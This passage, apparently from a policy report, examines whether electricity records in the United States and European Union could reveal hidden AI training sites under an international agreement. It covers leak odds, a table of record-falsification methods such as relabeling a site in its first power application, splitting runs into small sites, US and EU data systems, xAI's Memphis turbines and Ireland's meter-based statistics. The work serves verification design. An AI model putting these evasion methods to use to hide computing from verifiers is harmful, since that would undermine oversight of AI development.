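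Hagen notes that a conspiracy needs to stay hidden just long enough to achieve its purpose, and a training run may take only a few months. At the FBI rate, a conspiracy of 200 people has a less than 5 percent chance of being exposed within one year and a 21 percent chance within five.

The formula may understate how the risk of exposure grows over time. It treats leaks as what *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls memoryless, meaning that the chance of exposure next year does not depend on how long the secret has already lasted. A false electricity record could become riskier over time because the losses to other companies keep adding up. But the Octopus error in Britain lasted more than a year, which would be long enough for a training run.

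A verifier could try to raise the leak rate. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular face-to-face contact between employees and verifiers, and these measures could extend to power company staff. AI developers might still be a better source of whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If that many people knew about a secret project, the chance of exposure within five years would be 29 to 73 percent at the FBI rate. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could automate much of AI development, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

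Independent records also help once someone comes forward. A leak is not proof, and Hagen describes confessions about political assassinations that never settled anything. A government could dismiss a utility employee as a liar, but an inspector could check the employee's story against another company's data.

### Which holders count?

Many more organizations can hold records of the site than the n in the model. An organization makes falsification harder only if its records would have to change or if it could discover the falsification on its own.

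Copies of a single meter reading are the clearest example of records that are no harder to falsify when more companies hold them. For very large customers, a current transformer scales down the current before it reaches the meter, and the meter or billing software multiplies the result by a fixed ratio to compensate. If a technician entered half the correct ratio, the record would show 135 MW at a site that was using 270 MW. The grid company, the retailer and the settlement company would all receive the same wrong number, and each could honestly confirm it. The violator would have needed help from only one person, however many companies received the reading.

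Meters at the power plants and instruments at the local substation would still register the missing 135 MW, which could expose the falsification. A state-integrated utility may have the same instruments, but it controls all their records and can edit them together. Good protection therefore requires separate measurements under separate control. Two companies give less protection than they appear to if one state fund owns both, or if both rely on the same metering contractor.

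Evidence from outside the power system can be more independent than another electricity record. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten would combine power data with satellite images, and changing a meter setting does not alter the rooftop cooling equipment that those images show.

The number of record-holders that matter also depends on how the violator falsifies the record. The table below applies the model, again with q = 0.2, to several falsification methods in a liberalized market. The holder counts are rough. Survival means the electricity records do not expose the site.

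| Method | Who has to cooperate or fail to notice | n | Survival, no common order | Survival, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the site's use from the records | Grid company, system operator, settlement company, site's retailer, four competing retailers | 8 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Remove the site's use and report less generation to match | Grid company, system operator, site's retailer, power plant owner | 4 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
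| Put the site behind a power plant's own meter | Plant owner, grid company | 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Relabel the site with help from one insider | Grid company | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relabel the site in the first application for power | Nobody who knows the label is false | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A government would presumably choose from the bottom of this table. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments about leaks do not rule out small conspiracies that never need to add members. Relabeling in the first application can come close to such a conspiracy. The power companies' staff would have nothing to leak, so adding more companies would leave the survival probability at 1.00.

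A government that passed off a training site as a metals plant would have to explain why it had few workers and no ore. It could avoid this by calling the site a climate research center, which would account for the computers, the cooling equipment and the small staff. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling.

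A verifier could test such a label with better data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but they used data on network traffic, processors and memory as well as power. Electricity companies do not have the network, processor or memory data, so a verifier would have to collect it inside the data center.

### The case for one complete record

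When cheating is private, having many record-holders can make it harder for a verifier to conclude that no hidden sites remain. In a country with ten independent grid companies, that conclusion requires all ten to search properly. If each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A single, equally reliable national utility would have a 90 percent chance of completing the search, although its failure could affect the whole country instead of a tenth of it.

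A single set of accounts is particularly useful for detecting distributed training. Suppose a company splits a run among 20 sites that draw 6 MW each. In a liberalized market, the sites could be customers of different grid companies and retailers, each of which would see one unremarkable account. A national utility could search for steady loads that began within the same few months and for accounts that share an owner or bank details. It could also compare its customer accounts with its substation readings, which would make it harder for a bribed local manager to leave a site out.

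The verifier's work would be simpler too, because the verifier would need the cooperation of one company instead of dozens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that domestic authorities or the verifier inspect sites with unusually high power use, and says such inspections should be straightforward. It also says electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. That may be optimistic about detailed grid data, which Harack and colleagues worry could help an enemy. A cooperative utility could reduce this risk by searching its own records and giving the verifier only a list of suspect sites.

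Whether one complete record is better overall depends on whether the state or a private party is more likely to cheat. In the model with c = 0.5, eight holders expose state cheating with probability 0.52, compared with 0.20 for a single holder. Suppose that the single utility would find a privately hidden site with probability 0.9, and separate companies with probability 0.6. The single utility would then detect more cheating overall if private cheating made up more than about 51 percent of cases. These inputs are again invented, but the calculation shows why a verifier might prefer different arrangements in different countries.

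A verifier could also make a single record harder to falsify. It could ask the utility to hand over its readings every day, before anyone knew which sites would later come under suspicion, and put its own sealed meters at a sample of substations. The daily copies would make old records difficult to rewrite. They would not help if the readings were false from the start, and a government that controlled the utility could keep one set of figures for the engineers and another for the verifier. The government might also cooperate for years and then decide to cheat, when the utility's staff would already know what the verifier looked for.

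## What could a verifier learn from American records?

The United States publishes a lot of electricity data, but its power industry is only partly liberalized. Seven regional system operators run wholesale markets that cover about two-thirds of the country's electricity use. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, a private company with a local monopoly generates the power, owns the lines and bills the customers, while a state commission approves its prices. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates and transmits power for about 10 million people and sells most of it through 153 local utilities.

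Like a state-integrated utility, a private monopoly holds nearly all the records of a customer's electricity. But investors own the company, so a federal government that removed a data center from its accounts would have to make up the lost revenue. Some places combine a monopoly utility with a competitive wholesale market. Northern Virginia, a huge data center market, is part of PJM, the regional wholesale market for 13 states, but its main utility, Dominion Energy, still owns plants, lines and a retail business. PJM's settlement provides a second set of figures for Dominion's territory, but few competing retailers there would lose money if a customer disappeared from the accounts.

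Authority over the industry is split too. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) explain in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that state commissions set retail prices, while the federal government has authority over interstate power markets. The US energy secretary argued in October 2025 that connecting large loads to interstate lines was a federal matter, but according to Latitude Media, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) declined in June to take over the process from the states. Connection requests therefore remain scattered among many utilities. This would slow a federal search for a private violator, but it would also make it harder for the federal government to hide its own violation, because more people would have to keep quiet.

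### What is public?

The table lists the main public records. A balancing area is the territory in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal.

| Public record | What it covers | Delay | Could it show one large customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's hourly grid data | Demand and generation in each balancing area, and in parts of the largest ones | An hour to a day | Only in a small area |
| EIA's plant reports | Output and fuel of grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more | Two to three months for monthly data | Only through a plant that serves that customer |
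| EIA's utility sales data | Each utility's annual sales by class of customer | About 10 months after the year ends | Only at a small utility |
| FERC's wholesale filings | Contracts and sales, with the seller's and buyer's names | About a month after each quarter | Only if the customer buys wholesale |
| Smokestack monitoring data | Hourly output and emissions of most fossil-fuel units above 25 MW | One to four months | Only through a plant that serves that customer |
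| ERCOT's delayed disclosure | Bids, offers and output of individual market participants | 60 days | Only if the customer sells ERCOT the ability to cut its load |
| Gas pipeline postings | Daily deliveries scheduled at each point on an interstate pipeline | Same day | Only if its power plant has its own delivery point |

The hourly data would rarely reveal the 270 MW example site. Even on TVA's grid, which is much smaller than ERCOT's, the site would add only about 1.5 percent to the load, and a change in the weather could easily add more. But Grant County, Washington, has its own balancing area with an average load below 1,000 MW. The site would raise demand there by more than a quarter, and anyone could see the jump in the data the same day.

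Annual sales data have the same limitation. A rural cooperative that sold 1 million MWh a year would report about 3.4 million after connecting the site, and an analyst could hardly miss that increase. In statewide data, data centers become obvious only when there are many of them. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) describes one such state, Oregon, where data centers accounted for 96 percent of the growth in power sales since 2020.

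Filings with FERC are the closest public equivalent to the generators' invoices in a liberalized market. They list the buyer, but most data centers buy from a utility or retailer, so the filing would list that company instead. Several technology companies have subsidiaries that trade wholesale power and appear in the filings, though one subsidiary may buy for many sites. FERC also has little authority over sales within Texas.

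The Texas disclosure comes closest to a public meter reading. Some cryptocurrency mines earn money by letting ERCOT reduce their power use at short notice, and ERCOT's files list the consumption of such customers under code names. These records cover only customers who choose to take part, and a company with a secret training site would have no reason to.

None of these records would normally identify the example site by name. They would be more useful for checking an account the verifier already had. For example, if a utility claimed to have connected no large customers, a sudden increase in its annual sales would be hard to explain.

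### What is closed?

The most useful record, the customer's meter data, is usually confidential. Texas law treats this data as the customer's property. State commissions also let utilities file their special contracts with large customers under seal or with the price and load redacted. FERC restricts access to detailed grid maps and models because an attacker could use them.

Local governments may know about a project long before it appears in any electricity record, but developers often apply for permits through a company with an unfamiliar name and ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper. The city gave up the following year and released the figures, which showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of its water. Even with a public records law and a court on its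 side, the newspaper needed over a year to get the figures, which is longer than many training runs.

Companies' own reports reveal little about individual sites. Most large operators publish one electricity figure for the entire company, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Amazon's figure could therefore include its warehouses and grocery stores. Of 13 major operators examined in a 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately.

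Even system operators have incomplete data on large loads. Maksimov reports that most of these loads lack real-time monitoring equipment, so engineers investigating a sudden drop in demand have to use recordings from nearby points on the grid. One such drop occurred in Virginia, when a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centers to switch to their own generators at once. Data center operators can also move computing work between sites in response to prices, and a utility that sees one site's load fall may not know that another site's load has risen.

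Secrecy of this kind doesn't make the records false. A court or regulator can often order a company to produce them, and an AI agreement could give a verifier access as well. But it means that fewer outsiders can notice an inconsistency by chance, which weakens one of the main advantages of having many record-holders. (Classified government facilities have a further layer of secrecy.)

### Where do EIA's surveys stand?

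On February 22, 2024, the Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued over EIA's survey of cryptocurrency mines, arguing that no emergency justified skipping public comment. By March 1, EIA had agreed to drop the survey.

The case was mainly about procedure. It did not establish that EIA lacks the power to require such data, and the settlement let the agency propose a similar survey with the usual comment period. EIA has taken this slower route with data centers. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), senators urged the agency to require annual reports from data centers and other large loads. EIA replied that it would first run voluntary pilots in three regions, then a second round in at least three more states, and finish both by September 30, 2026.

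In its pilots, EIA asked for much less than a verifier would need. It planned to ask each company about at least one data center in its region, so a company with ten sites could choose which one to describe. Voltgrid News found no published pilot results in late November, when the agency proposed its national survey, Form EIA-872. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. Each data center would file once a year, starting in 2027 with figures for the previous year. A training run that ended in the spring of 2026 would therefore appear, if at all, in an annual total filed a year later.

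EIA would also collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that limits their use to statistics, so it could not pass a site's answers to the officials enforcing an AI agreement, let alone to a foreign verifier. Congress would have to change the law, or the agreement would need a separate reporting system.

Reports from utilities may prove more useful. The bill that adds computing sites to EIA's annual utility form is now law (Associated Press, *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays*, 2026). According to a sponsor's fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately. The annual sales data in the table above come from this form, and EIA publishes them for each utility. If a small utility had only one data center, the new figure could be a public record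 of that site's electricity purchases, unless EIA withheld it.

EIA could then compare the sales to data centers that utilities report in each area with the purchases that data centers report. If a utility reported selling 5 million MWh to data centers, but the data centers in its territory reported buying only 4 million, the difference would suggest that some operators had not answered or had understated their use. The comparison would miss a site that the utility had recorded as a metals plant, and any electricity that a data center generated for itself.

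Grid operators want more information for their own reasons. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a plan under which large users in PJM's territory could lose some of their power during shortages. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM sent FERC a proposal in November, and that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also sent FERC its standards for computing loads of 50 MW or more that month.

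Some customers may have a reason to stay off a registry that exposes them to power cuts. A company could also stay below NERC's size limit by splitting a training run among, for example, 20 sites of 6 MW each, though all of them would have to answer EIA's proposed survey if answering became mandatory.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no working national record of electricity use by individual data centers. It has pilot surveys, a proposed annual survey and a new law that EIA has yet to put into practice.

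### How did outsiders count xAI's turbines?

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, announced in June 2024 that it would build a large AI cluster called Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By September, Musk said that 100,000 H100 chips were running there, which would need about 130 MW before cooling.

The grid could not supply that much. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, had about 8 MW available at the site at first and 50 MW after an upgrade. TVA, which supplies MLGW, has to approve very large new loads, and its board did not approve xAI's request for 150 MW until November. Anyone who compared the number of chips with the grid connection could have worked out that, if all the chips were running at full power, at least 80 MW had to come from somewhere else.

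The power came from gas turbines that xAI had brought in on trailers. Residents and environmental groups knew about some of them early on. In August 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, wrote to the county health department about at least 18 turbines that had no air pollution permits. Local officials held that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit. So the permit file, normally one of the best public records of on-site generation, did not exist when the turbines mattered most.

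In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines. The law center then arranged flights over the site with SouthWings, a nonprofit that works with volunteer pilots. Photographs from March showed 35 turbines, which the law center estimated had a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were in use. The groups flew again in April with a thermal camera, and the images showed heat from 33 turbines.

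A 150 MW substation opened at the site in the spring, and xAI began removing some of the turbines. In July, the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW.

The flights are encouraging for a verifier in some ways. People with a small plane and a camera corrected an official account within weeks, without access to electricity records. Their images showed which turbines were hot, which is better evidence of use than a permit. But the images could not show how much electricity the turbines produced over a month, or what the chips used it for.

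The xAI case gives little support to the idea that independent electricity companies expose hidden loads. The two suppliers were public bodies, one federal and one municipal, and neither gave the public a full count of the turbines. That count came from people worried about air pollution. xAI wasn't hiding the cluster, since Musk regularly boasted about it. Although outsiders knew where to look, they didn't establish the number of turbines until March 2025, about nine months after the announcement and long after a 90-day training run could have finished.

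The same flights would also be harder to arrange over a secret government site, because a government can close the airspace and a foreign verifier can't charter a local plane without permission. The verifier would have to rely on satellites or negotiate the right to fly.

### Will more data centers leave the grid's records?

Memphis may become less unusual. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades those centers need, in order to protect other customers from higher bills. Klaus and MacCarthy point out that state legislatures and commissions would have to enforce the pledge, and that only some states have adopted even parts of it.

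The pledge lets a company either buy power from a new plant over the public grid or build a plant next to the data center, and the choice affects what evidence a verifier could find. If the company buys power over the grid, the grid company, the system operator and the plant owner all keep records, and a direct contract with the plant may name the data center's owner. If it builds its own plant, much of the electricity may never pass through a grid meter.

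Large on-site plants still leave public evidence. In the settlement example, a 1,000 MW gas plant sends 270 MW to a data center behind the same meter and 730 MW to the grid. If the plant were in Texas, an analyst could compare its hourly output in the smokestack data with the figure ERCOT discloses after 60 days. Gas plants use a few percent of their output to run their own equipment, so a gap of 27 percent would need another explanation. Nuclear plants have no smokestack data, but the US nuclear regulator publishes each reactor's power level daily, which would allow a similar check. This method is an inference from how the records work, and it would fail if the plant's owner falsified one of the two figures or if both came from a meter that left out the data center's share.

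Small turbines are much harder to track. Those in Memphis averaged about 12 MW each, and smokestack monitoring is generally required only above 25 MW. A plant with no grid connection also does not have to file EIA's plant reports. The turbines' gas use is more difficult to hide. At a typical efficiency of 33 percent, turbines supplying 130 MW would burn about 31 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly as much as 180,000 American homes. Pipeline postings would show this use if the site had its own delivery point. If the site bought from a city gas utility, as one in Memphis could, the postings would show only the city's total, and the utility's confidential bill to the site would be the better record.

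Under the pledge, the companies also promised to make their backup generators available to grid operators in emergencies, so the operators should learn what generators each site has. A verifier could use that information if a government agreed to switch a data center off. The companies also promised to pay for the power they had reserved, whether or not they used it. Virginia already has a similar rule for customers of 25 MW or more, who must pay at least 85 percent of their contracted grid costs and 60 percent of their generation costs for at least 14 years. Under such contracts, a customer's payments are a weaker indication of how much electricity it used, so a verifier would need the meter readings themselves.

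### How much can researchers map from outside?

Researchers have begun to build their own lists of data centers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 of the largest American sites, with an average capacity of 40 MW. According to the latest estimate from this work, reported by Fortune, these sites use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of about 23 MW each. The Department of Energy estimated that all American data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, or roughly 176 terawatt-hours, so more than half of the total may go to sites that are not on the list.

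Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, studies fewer sites in more detail. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's staff find sites through news reports, rumors and existing databases, then examine building permits, other local documents and satellite images. They infer a site's power use mainly from its cooling equipment, which is usually on the roof or beside the building because AI chips give off so much heat. They count and measure the cooling units and fans, then use a model to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the site's power draw and amount of computing.

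Epoch AI estimated 691 MW for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio by combining images of its cooling equipment with land use maps and permits for gas turbines. For Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis cluster, it found that the company had put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed them. Epoch AI estimated that 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2, based partly on the state of the turbines and batteries and partly on Musk's posts, a kind of evidence that a government hiding a site would not provide.

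The cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run, so a site estimated at 270 MW could be using anywhere from 135 to 540 MW. The estimate is accurate enough to tell a large AI data center from a warehouse, but a company could double the number of chips at a declared site without the estimate clearly contradicting its declaration. Meter readings would remove this uncertainty, if the verifier could get them.

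Epoch AI acknowledges larger gaps in its coverage. In November 2025, its map covered about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. No news report or database mentions some sites, and many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. A 100 MW site could run about 75,000 H100s. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is using a data center, because AI developers rent capacity from other companies and sometimes keep the arrangement secret.

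This work is easier in the United States than it would be in many countries because permits are often public and local opponents have a strong interest in reading them. Klaus and MacCarthy report that opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Opponents may look into who owns the land, how much power the site will use and whether the turbines have permits. A small site in a building that already has a large power connection would attract much less attention, and it might not need a new permit that mentions computing.

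## What could a verifier learn from European Union records?

In much of the United States, one company holds nearly all of a customer's electricity records. European Union (EU) law makes it much harder for one company to hold that much information about a large customer, because it separates the companies that run high-voltage grids from those that generate and sell power.

Most member states apply the strictest form of this separation, under which the owner of a power producer or retailer cannot also control the transmission grid. A state can still own both if separate public bodies control them. Sweden, for example, owns the power company Vattenfall, while a government agency, Svenska kraftnät, runs the transmission grid. France uses a weaker form. The state owns the power company EDF, which holds about half of the grid operator RTE through a parent company, but RTE must have its own staff,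 offices and computer systems, and a different auditor from EDF's.

Suppose the French government wanted to erase the 270 MW example site from the records, and the site was an EDF customer connected directly to RTE's grid. EDF could delete the bills, but the meter readings would be on RTE's computers, which EDF's staff cannot access. Separation therefore increases the number of record-holders even where the state owns all of them. It probably does less to reduce the chance that both companies are ordered to delete their records, since the same government owns both.

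The rules for local grids are looser. A local grid company must be legally separate from any retailer in the same group, but member states can exempt companies with fewer than 100,000 customers. Germany has more than 800 local grid companies, and most are small enough to qualify for the exemption. A 300 MW site would need a connection to a larger grid, but a 6 MW site in a distributed training run could be on a small town's network, where one municipal utility may both read the meter and send the bill.

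### What do the EU's three reporting systems collect?

The EU has three systems that could help a verifier. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) runs a public data platform. The Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) collects confidential reports of wholesale trades under the REMIT regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps a database on data centers.

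| | ENTSO-E platform | REMIT reports | Data center database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Load, generation, cross-border exchanges and outages, mostly by the hour or quarter-hour | Trades and orders, with parties, price and quantity | Yearly energy use, capacity and water use of each site |
| Who submits | Grid operators, power exchanges, generators and some large consumers | Trading companies, or exchanges and brokers for them | Data center operators |
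| Who can read it | Anyone | ACER and national authorities | The Commission and national authorities; the public gets totals |
| Penalties for false reports | Left to national regulators | Fines by national regulators, under EU minimum rules | Set by each member state |

Regulation 543/2013 created the ENTSO-E platform to give small traders the same information as large ones. *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (Hirth, Mühlenpfordt and Bulkeley, 2018) counts 49 types of data on the platform and estimates that several thousand companies supply them through about 50 intermediaries.

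Grid operators calculate the platform's load figures by adding up the output of power plants and subtracting net exports and the power that storage absorbs, rather than by reading customers' meters. If a retailer left the example site out of its accounts, the published load would still include the site's electricity, unless someone also falsified a plant's output or a flow at the border.

The site would be difficult to pick out, however, because the platform shows load only for countries and other large areas. Outages are a partial exception. Companies must report when 100 MW or more of a large consumer's demand becomes unavailable, and the platform publishes the total for each price zone. But according to *FAQ EU Transparency Regulation*, a page on the German grid operators' Netztransparenz site, producers and consumers must decide for themselves whether the regulation covers them, so a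 company with a secret data center would presumably not report its outages.

### How accurate is the public platform?

Hirth and colleagues examined the platform's data from 2015 and 2016. The load figures were complete for about a third of the countries, and many differed by more than 10 percent from Eurostat's figures or ENTSO-E's own monthly statistics. Austria's load was about 20 percent lower on the platform, which left out railroads and large industrial sites with their own generation. A data center with an on-site power plant could be left out for the same reason.

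In Germany, the platform's total for generation in 2016 was 29 terawatt-hours lower than the federal statistics office's, and Hirth and colleagues could not find out why. The gap is as large as the annual use of 12 example sites. Honest companies can create gaps by using different definitions or reporting data late, so a verifier could not treat a gap of that size as evidence of cheating or a hidden load.

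Hirth and colleagues blamed many of the problems on weak incentives. ENTSO-E left data quality to the companies that submitted the data, and Hirth and colleagues knew of no real penalty for those companies' errors. National regulators seemed to lack the staff or the motivation to impose sanctions. A user who found an error could wait weeks or months for a reply.

Some of these problems have lasted. In its opinion on an updated manual for the platform, ACER welcomed ENTSO-E's work on data quality but asked for further improvement and more consistent definitions. In a more recent presentation, Canaydin, Mascarenhas and Kazmi list missing values, nonsense values and incompatible sources among the platform's problems.

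### Could trading records reveal a large customer?

Records collected under REMIT, a 2011 regulation against insider trading and market manipulation, would be more useful for finding the example site. Companies must send ACER details of their wholesale trades by the next working day for standard contracts and within a month for individually negotiated ones.

Sales to final customers are usually exempt from reporting, unless the contract is to supply a site that could use 600 GWh or more a year. That is a steady load of about 68 MW, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling. At full capacity the example site would use 2,628 GWh a year, so ACER should receive its supply contract, including the buyer's name, even if the site bought from an ordinary retailer. A buyer of this size must also register with a national regulator and disclose who ultimately controls it.

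A verifier with access to these reports could list the EU's largest electricity customers and ask about any it did not recognize. The list would omit the 6 MW sites of a distributed training run, because each would be far below the threshold. It could also omit a data center supplied by its own parent, such as a state power company, because companies have to report contracts within their own group only if ACER asks. The delivery zone given in the reports may be an entire country, which would not help the verifier find the site. A buyer could also describe its data center as a metals plant.

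A verifier would have a hard time getting these reports. ACER can share them with national energy, financial and competition authorities, which must keep them secret, but not with a foreign body checking an AI agreement. The EU would probably have to change the law or negotiate a special arrangement.

The 2024 revision of REMIT lets ACER inspect companies' premises and take statements in cross-border cases, although national regulators still impose the fines. For breaches of the reporting rules, each country's maximum fine must be at least 1 percent of a company's annual turnover, compared with 15 percent for market manipulation. Such fines could deter a private company from filing a false report, but they would do little to deter a government that told its own power company to file one, because the company would pay the fine to the government that owns it.

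### How many data centers reported?

The third system collects data directly from data center operators. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 covers sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, enough to power fewer than 400 H100s, though it exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) require operators to report each site's name, owner, operator and location, its installed computing power, and the annual energy use of the whole site and of its computing equipment.

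This is close to what a verifier would want in a declaration, but most operators have not supplied it. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, write that about 770 data centers, 36 percent of those eligible, had reported by April 2026, after the Commission had completed two annual rounds. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the data reliable. If the unreliable data were spread evenly across the reporting sites, the EU would have dependable figures for about 29 percent of eligible sites.

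National authorities can check the reports, but the EU does not yet require an outside audit. A July draft of a follow-up regulation mentions auditing only as an option for the Commission to consider by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

It is also difficult to identify who owns the chips at colocation sites, which Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) defines as facilities where customers install and manage their own equipment. An earlier draft of the follow-up regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would let operators of these sites collect figures from their customers anonymously. A report could then give the correct amount of electricity without revealing whose chips used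 it.

### Should the public see each site's figures?

The public can see only combined figures from the database. According to Schmidt and Joyner, the Commission's first draft, from December 2023, called for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then both proposed the same clause, which made all information about individual sites confidential. The Commission added it to the final regulation almost word for word. The clause treats this information as commercially confidential, which lets authorities refuse freedom of information requests. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* traces part of the regulation's preamble to the same lobbying documents.

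The companies argue for secrecy mainly on commercial grounds. Competitors can infer from a site's power use how much computing capacity it has and how quickly that capacity is growing. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for extra safeguards for the part of the reports that covers floor area, installed power, data traffic and storage. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. People close to the Commission gave another reason for secrecy, that operators might stop reporting if the figures became public.

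Critics object mainly to the blanket nature of the clause. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that authorities should decide case by case which information to protect. The EU directive behind the regulation partly supports the critics, because it requires member states to make operators publish data about their sites, with an exception for trade secrets. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

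The Commission's concern about losing reports is understandable, but nearly two-thirds of eligible sites are missing even with confidentiality. Penalties for operators that fail to report might work better. A verifier could perhaps negotiate access to the confidential figures, but outsiders still could not check them.

The European Commission intends to publish a little more. In September it released the final text of the follow-up regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, would have two months to scrutinize the regulation. It also reports that the first public labels for individual sites should appear in 2027.

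In the July draft, the label grades a site on water use and on its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. PUE does not reveal how large a site is, since a 1 MW site and a 300 MW site could both have a PUE of 1.15. But a verifier that also had a meter reading could use the PUE to estimate how much power reaches the computing equipment. If the example site drew 270 MW and had a PUE of 1.15, the estimate would be about 235 MW.

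### How did Ireland count its data centers?

Ireland has much better data because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) works from electricity meter data and does not depend on operators to respond. The CSO found that data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23 percent of the country's metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015. This is an average load of about 875 MW, and more electricity than all of Ireland's urban households used.

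The readings come from ESB Networks, the company that runs the local grids. According to the notes to the Central Statistics Office's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, the office receives the data under Ireland's Statistics Act, and they cover all of the roughly 2.6 million meters on the public grid. The office has to search every meter because data centers are spread across several tariff groups.

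The CSO checks every meter that records more than 1 GWh a year, a threshold well below the consumption of any site an AI agreement would be likely to limit. One GWh a year is an average load of 114 kW, enough for fewer than 90 H100s. A 6 MW site would use about 50 times as much. The CSO would therefore check all 20 sites in the distributed training example, though it could still misclassify one that had a convincing false label.

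The series is credible partly because the Central Statistics Office (CSO) doesn't need the data centers' cooperation and partly because the readings affect what customers and retailers pay. The CSO also publishes its method, and its results have been stable. The quarterly figures for 2024 in its *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) add up to 6,969 GWh, and the latest release gives 6,973 GWh for the same year. Both totals could still omit the same site.

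Ireland's small size also makes a mislabeled data center easier to notice. All customers other than data centers used 394 GWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If the example site had opened at the start of 2025 labeled as a metals plant, it would have added 2,365 GWh to their total, six times the actual increase. The CSO or an outside analyst would surely have asked which plant was responsible. In Germany, which uses about 14 times as much electricity, the same site would have added about 0.5 percent to national consumption. Even in Ireland, one 6 MW site would add 53 GWh, which could be mistaken for normal growth.

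The Irish case only partly supports the idea that records are reliable because many independent companies hold them. All of the readings come from ESB Networks, which belongs to ESB, a state-controlled group that also generates and sells electricity. But competing retailers use the same readings to bill their customers, so ESB Networks could not easily change them for the CSO alone. EirGrid, a separate state-owned company, operates the transmission grid and has its own measurements of the power that flows through it. The CSO adds a check from outside the power industry.

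A verifier would still need more than the published series. The CSO released its 2025 figures in July 2026, so a training run from January 2025 would have appeared in them a year and a half later. A new site may at first use too little power to meet the search thresholds, in which case the CSO adds it in a later revision. The data also leave out electricity that sites generate for themselves. The CSO publishes only national totals because Irish law lets it use individual meter readings only for statistics, and American law restricts EIA's surveys in the same way.

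### What do neighboring countries measure?

A government that controlled every electricity record in its own country would still not control its neighbors' records. The grid operators on both sides of a cross-border power line need to agree on how much electricity flowed through it, because they settle payments with each other. Operators in continental Europe also compare scheduled exchanges with actual ones, which is how they traced missing energy to Kosovo and Serbia in 2018.

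One EU government cannot order another country's grid operator to change a reading. If a government ordered its domestic record-holders to falsify their records, a foreign operator's records would therefore be beyond its reach, unless the two governments were cheating together.

How much this helps depends on where a country gets its electricity. Suppose a country generates 40 terawatt-hours a year, imports another 5, and wants to hide the 2.4 that the example site uses. If it reported imports of only 2.6 terawatt-hours, its neighbors' records would show all 5. But if it reported the imports correctly and understated its own generation by 2.4, every reading at the border would match.

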